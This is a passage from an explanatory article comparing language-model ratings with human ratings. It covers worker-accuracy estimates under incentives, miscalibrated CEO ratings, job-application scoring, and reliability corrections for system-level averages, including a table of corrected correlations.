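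One page is a noisy sample, so the best estimate lies between the worker's result on that page and the overall average. For a worker with three correct out of ten, GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged about 36%, and people's averaged about 35% when the rating had no consequences for the worker. Individual people's estimates varied widely around their average, whereas the page result explained 99% of the variance in the model's ratings. After adjusting for how misleading the page was, the model's error was 8.9 percentage points smaller than an individual person's.

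When raters knew that the rating would determine a bonus, people gave ratings about 10 points higher, but the model's ratings did not change. The model's advantage in accuracy grew to 12.6 points. Without the bonus, averaging the estimates of a large panel of people would remove most of their error, because it was largely random, but averaging would not remove the generosity that came with the bonus.

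The task favours models because the prompt contains every number needed for a good estimate. Scoring an essay requires much more judgement. When Rilke and Sliwka asked the same model to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies, it had no objective measure to work from. They told it to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, and it gave that rating to 0.2% of the executives. This is wrong whichever executives were the worst, because a fifth of them must be in the bottom fifth.

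In a third test, they had GPT-5-mini write job applications at five preset levels of quality, then rate them without knowing the levels. On a general scale, its ratings differed from the preset level by about 0.75 points when it saw one application at a time and by about 0.51 when it saw five together. The preset levels are a weaker standard than the typing results, because a model told to write a bad application may not write a bad one.

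### Averages over many texts

A model's scores can be accurate enough to rank authors or AI systems and still be poor for individual texts. Suppose real differences between systems contribute a variance of 1 to both human and model scores, everything else about an answer contributes a variance of 9, and people and the model agree only on the systems. Their scores for single answers then correlate at 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If people and the model score the same 36 answers from each system, their average scores for the systems correlate at 1/(1 + 9/36), or 0.80. A company could use those averages to choose between chatbots, but a student's mark on a single essay would be nearly arbitrary.

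Contreras reports measurements for both individual answers and system averages. To test the questionnaire, the study collected 2,500 answers from the 25 systems. A panel of three models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. People agreed only modestly about individual answers, with ICCs of 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the trait. Yet the average ratings of each system by people and by the model raters correlated at 0.51 across the five traits. The human averages were based on a median of 37 ratings per system and had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating of one answer would have a reliability of only about 0.01 to 0.04 as a measure of the whole system.

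The last column below, calculated from the published figures, corrects each correlation for the random error in people's averages.

| Trait | People with model raters | Reliability of people's averages | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.95 |

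These estimates are rough because they are based on only 25 systems. For example, the uncorrected interval for verbosity runs from 0.11 to 0.82. Still, the estimates suggest that the model raters ranked the systems much as people would on most traits, with deference the most likely exception. They do not show how well a model's score for a single answer matches people's scores.

The correction also weakens the evidence that models rely too much on length when judging verbosity. Contreras infers this bias from the correlation between verbosity scores and the systems' average word count, which was 0.87 for the model raters and 0.44 for people. But random error alone would lower the correlation for people. Dividing 0.44 by √0.31 gives 0.79, so people may judge verbosity by length almost as much as the models do.
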